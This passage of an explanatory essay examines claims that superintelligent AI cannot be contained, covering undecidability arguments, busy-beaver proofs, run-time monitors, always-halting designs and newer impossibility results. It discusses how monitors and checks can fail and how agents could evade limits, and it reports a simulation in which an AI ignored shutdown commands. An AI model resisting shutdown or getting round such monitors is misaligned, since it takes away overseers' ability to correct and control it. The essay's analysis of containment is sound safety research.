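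Undecidability counts against fully predicting what a system will do, but people can often guarantee that a system meets a requirement without such a prediction. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its programmers can make sure that all its moves are legal. In describing the proof, Haider also repeats the weak step in the original, the inference that a superintelligence's behaviour is undecidable because the superintelligence can emulate any computation.

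Haider sets this result beside four other limits, which concern quite different things:

- **Incompleteness:** An AI cannot consistently obey the order "Disobey this order", which Haider compares to Gödel's unprovable statements. This shows that people can give impossible orders, but not that an AI would fail to obey sensible ones.
- **Indeterminacy:** No fixed set of rules may be able to capture human morality.
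- **Incorrigibility:** An AI may resist shutdown if its goals give it a reason to. Haider cites a simulation by Ryan Carey in which an AI with a badly specified reward ignored commands to shut down.
- **Unverifiability:** By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. An AI that acts only when it can prove the results will be good may therefore be unable to approve a more powerful successor.

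Haider writes that these limits "collectively prove" that containment is impossible, but together they don't prove it. In the simulation, one badly designed system ignored shutdown commands, which is evidence of a danger, not of an impossibility. Indeterminacy does add something important, because if nobody can define "harm" exactly, engineers could not write down what a perfect checker is supposed to check.

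Haider advises giving up on perfect containment and putting the resources into detecting harmful behaviour early, monitoring systems as they run and keeping humans involved in decisions. Haider also recommends formal verification, even though it cannot guarantee complete safety. None of this advice depends on an impossibility proof, since it would be just as sensible if perfect containment were possible but very difficult.

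## What the result says about systems people build

In February 2021, a month after the journal version came out, CSER published its response. Many press summaries had treated the paper as a refutation of safe AI design. If they were right, researchers would have to move resources out of formal verification and AI safety, because the goals of both fields would be impossible. CSER answered that engineers only need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

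CSER also mentioned that researchers have formally verified an operating system. This example is stronger than CSER made it look, because an operating system runs programs that its designers have never seen. A correct one can stop those programs from overwriting each other's memory, whatever they compute. So engineers can sometimes prove a useful guarantee even about a system that runs arbitrary programs.

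Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", as in train scheduling, and would be unusable for the global problems that people would want a superintelligence to solve. They may be right about those problems, but most jobs are smaller. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems in safety-critical roles, and notes that tasks very often don't need state-of-the-art intelligence. A future self-driving car might outperform every human driver and still pose a negligible risk of escaping control, because it could do little except drive.

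CSER's other suggestion, an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, would make current AI agents much less useful, because much of their usefulness comes from writing code, running it, reading any error message and trying again. A user might tell an agent, "Run this script, and when it finishes, delete the old files." That request has the same form as HaltHarm, with deletion in place of harm. If the agent always complies, no algorithm can predict for every script whether the files will survive. But most scripts people write obviously finish, and a user who wants to keep the files can deny the agent permission to delete them.

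### Busy beavers

Busy beavers are a good test of how much it helps to ask about particular programs instead of arbitrary ones, because mathematicians have tried to determine whether each machine up to a given size halts. Tibor Radó introduced busy beavers in 1962 as the machines that write the most symbols before halting. He also defined a closely related number, S(n), which is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol machine with n states can take from a blank tape before it halts.

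No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, anyone could find out whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never halts.

The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963, Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 symbols. Brady predicted a year later that nobody would ever prove it was the champion. The five-state case was still open when Alfonseca and colleagues published in January 2021. They reported that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but that nobody had proved it.

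In spring 2024, an online collaboration released a proof, checked with the proof assistant Coq, that 47,176,870 steps is the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but after leaving out redundant ones, the collaboration had to settle only 181,385,789. They ran these through a series of programs called deciders, each of which can settle some large family of machines.

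Most of the deciders look for a set of configurations that the machine starts in and can never leave, and that contains no halting configuration. Finding such a set proves, without running the machine forever, that it never halts. Engineers can use the same method to prove that a program is harmless, by finding a set of states that the program never leaves and that contains no harmful state.

None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

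This is good evidence for CSER's view that people can settle particular cases without a general method. It also counts against CSER's remark that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort", because nobody designed the thirteen machines; they turned up in an exhaustive list of tiny programs. CSER could reply that engineers don't choose software from exhaustive lists, but engineers don't write the internals of a trained neural network line by line either.

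The six-state case is still open, and some six-state machines look as hard to settle as serious open problems in mathematics. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. One 748-state machine halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, leads to a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can use it to prove the value of S(748). Every S(n) is a definite number, but no single method finds them all. As Alfonseca and colleagues write, the complexity of the algorithm needed to find S(n) has to grow without bound as n grows.

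### Rejecting some harmless programs

Engineers can work around the theorem in several ways if they accept an imperfect checker. One is to use a one-sided checker, which never approves a harmful program but may reject harmless ones.

In the paper's setting, such a checker is easy to write because the harmful operation has a name. The checker approves a program only if its code contains no call to HarmHumans() and no way to create one while the program runs. Reading the code takes finite time, so the checker always answers. It rejects HaltHarm whichever machine T it contains, which is a mistake if T never halts. It also rejects the version that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, without having to settle the conjecture.

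Real programming languages have no command called HarmHumans(). A hospital computer could kill a patient with the same command it uses to adjust a ventilator, and whether an email does harm depends on its content and who reads it. A checker that rejected every program able to adjust ventilators or send emails would be safe, but it would approve few of the programs a hospital wants to run.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes proof-carrying code, a less wasteful kind of one-sided checking. The developer supplies a program with a proof that it obeys some policy, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. For certain policies, a compiler can write the proof automatically. Englert and colleagues recommended much the same arrangement for intelligent machines. This approach still rejects harmless programs if nobody can find a proof for them, and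 somebody still has to state the policy exactly.

### Limiting time or memory

Whether a program does harm within k steps is decidable, because a checker can run it in isolation for k steps and see whether it does. A program that passes might do harm at step k + 1, so its operators have to switch it off before then or test it again. The isolated run must also reproduce everything the program would react to. That is easy for HaltHarm, which reacts only to T and I, but nobody can do it for a program that reacts to the state of the world.

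A limit on memory removes undecidability. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states. If it receives no outside input, it must halt or return to an earlier state within 2ᴹ steps, so a checker could determine whether it halts by running it until one of these happens. Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to any of them.

In practice this helps very little. Just 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A checker that examined a trillion trillion states every second would need more than 10⁵⁸ years to check them all.

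### Blocking the harmful act

The paper's Control function must decide before the program starts. Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a program as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. For example, a rule might forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. To enforce this, a monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

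A monitor can deal with HaltHarm just as easily, without predicting whether T will halt. It lets T run and stops HaltHarm if the program ever reaches the call to HarmHumans().

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares checking programs before they run with monitoring them as they run. A mechanism that accepts or rejects programs in advance can enforce only decidable policies. A monitor only has to detect a forbidden event before it happens. One example is a rule against writing to a disk's boot sector, modeled as the first 512 cells of a machine's tape. By the same reduction as for harm, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever write there, but a monitor can block the write when the program attempts it.

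Run-time blocking is the strongest reply to the paper's title, because it can stop a harmful act without stopping harmless runs, even when prediction is impossible. But it doesn't work for every kind of harm. Schneider proved that monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules whose violation always shows up at a definite point in a run. "Leak no information about the password" is not a safety property, because whether an output leaks information depends on what the program would have printed if the password had been different. "Every patient eventually gets treatment" isn't one either, because however long a patient has waited, treatment could still come.

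Hamlen and colleagues showed that monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. Schneider had already given an example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. This matters whenever people depend on a machine to keep working. If a computer is running a ward's ventilators, stopping it may be the most harmful thing a monitor could do.

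A monitor also needs the power to stop the program, protection from tampering, and a complete list of the ways to commit the forbidden act. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A superintelligence might well find one missing from the list. That is a serious reason to doubt that monitors could contain it, but it has nothing to do with undecidability.

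### Building machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems and propose building only systems that people can check. Developers would start with a few components proven to have a desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a feed-forward neural network always halts because it passes data once through a fixed series of layers, doing a fixed amount of arithmetic. It still halts if developers add more layers.

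Melo and colleagues then assume that someone has written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If the network's inputs are L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ of them. Running the judge on each output as it appears, and replacing any that fails with a stock answer that passes, takes far less computation. The system then never produces an output that the judge rejects. This is run-time blocking again, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

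Their title is too strong, because halting alone does not make safety decidable. Englert and colleagues' railway-switch software always halts, yet its safety is undecidable. The exhaustive check also depends on the inputs having a fixed length. The filter doesn't need that limit, since it checks one output at a time.

Running a language model in a loop can break the guarantee. The model writes text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and developers make sure it halts by capping the number of pieces. An agent runs the model repeatedly, acting and seeing the result each time, perhaps forever. The judge has approved individual outputs but not the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues add that agents able to write and run their own code can more easily escape the limits on when they must stop.

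They suggest a step counter for the whole system, or a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any possible reward for continuing. They also want the number of possibilities to stay manageable, and give 2⁸⁰ as an example. An 80-bit memory has that many states, and every modern AI system has far more. They claim only that halting makes alignment possible to check, not that it makes a system aligned.

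### Newer impossibility proofs

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but proves that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems at once. Checking even a single system can be intractable. In the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Similarly, a computer could in principle work out the right move in each of the roughly 10⁴⁴ chess positions, but nobody can carry out the calculation.

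CSER's objection applies to both points. Engineers don't need a certificate for all finite systems, and they can avoid designs that are especially hard to check. Gumbau Mezquita answers that an AI that can rewrite itself could become a system nobody has checked. For certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

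The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always prints a number other than 7, and each self-modification adds 1 to the number it prints. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, since a program that prints 6 is safe now but unsafe after one change. But a program that starts at 8 will go on to print 9, 10, 11 and so on, so we can prove that it will always be safe even though it never stops changing.

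CSER's objection holds for self-modification too. The theorem rules out a method that covers every program, but engineers might still prove that one system will stay safe through all the changes it can make. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system then loses some of its ability to improve itself. Designers could also make the system stop after each change until a checker has approved the new version. This takes time, but without the pause the new version would act before anyone had checked it.

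Gumbau Mezquita makes a better case against relying on tests. Any test covers a finite number of inputs, so a system could pass every test at every stage and still misbehave on all the inputs nobody tried. A proof about the system's code can cover those inputs too.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) come closer to answering CSER, because they construct one explicit program that defeats a given checker, even if the checker may decline to answer. They call a system *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A group of people *trust* a system if they all assume it is accurate. A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

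In the simplest case, the AI system A always gives an answer and never behaves randomly. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on the program's own code to determine whether the program always stops. If A answers yes, the program loops forever; otherwise, it stops at once. An accurate A can't answer yes, because the program would then loop forever, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof, but A can never give the right answer.

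They prove the same for harm, provided that A always halts and does nothing harmful itself. Adding a time limit doesn't help much either. For any limit on the number of steps, they construct a program with a short proof that it won't halt within the limit. A must answer "don't know" about this program unless A runs for almost as long as the limit.

"Human-level" is a demanding standard here, because a single failure is enough to fall short of it. People would fail a similar test. A program could ask one particular mathematician whether it will stop, then loop forever if she says yes and stop otherwise. If she never makes a false claim, she can't say yes, even though colleagues who trust her can see that the program will stop.

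The result answers part of CSER's objection, since it identifies a particular program that a particular checker can't handle. But that program exists only to consult the checker and do the opposite, and engineers have no reason to build it. Panigrahy and Sharan admit that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that general-purpose AI systems might come to make such self-referential calls.

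Even then, the checker's failure would matter little. In the version of the argument about harm, the program attacks people if A classifies it as harmless and does nothing otherwise. It is harmless only as long as A never makes the mistake of classifying it as harmless, so a cautious engineer would want to reject it anyway.
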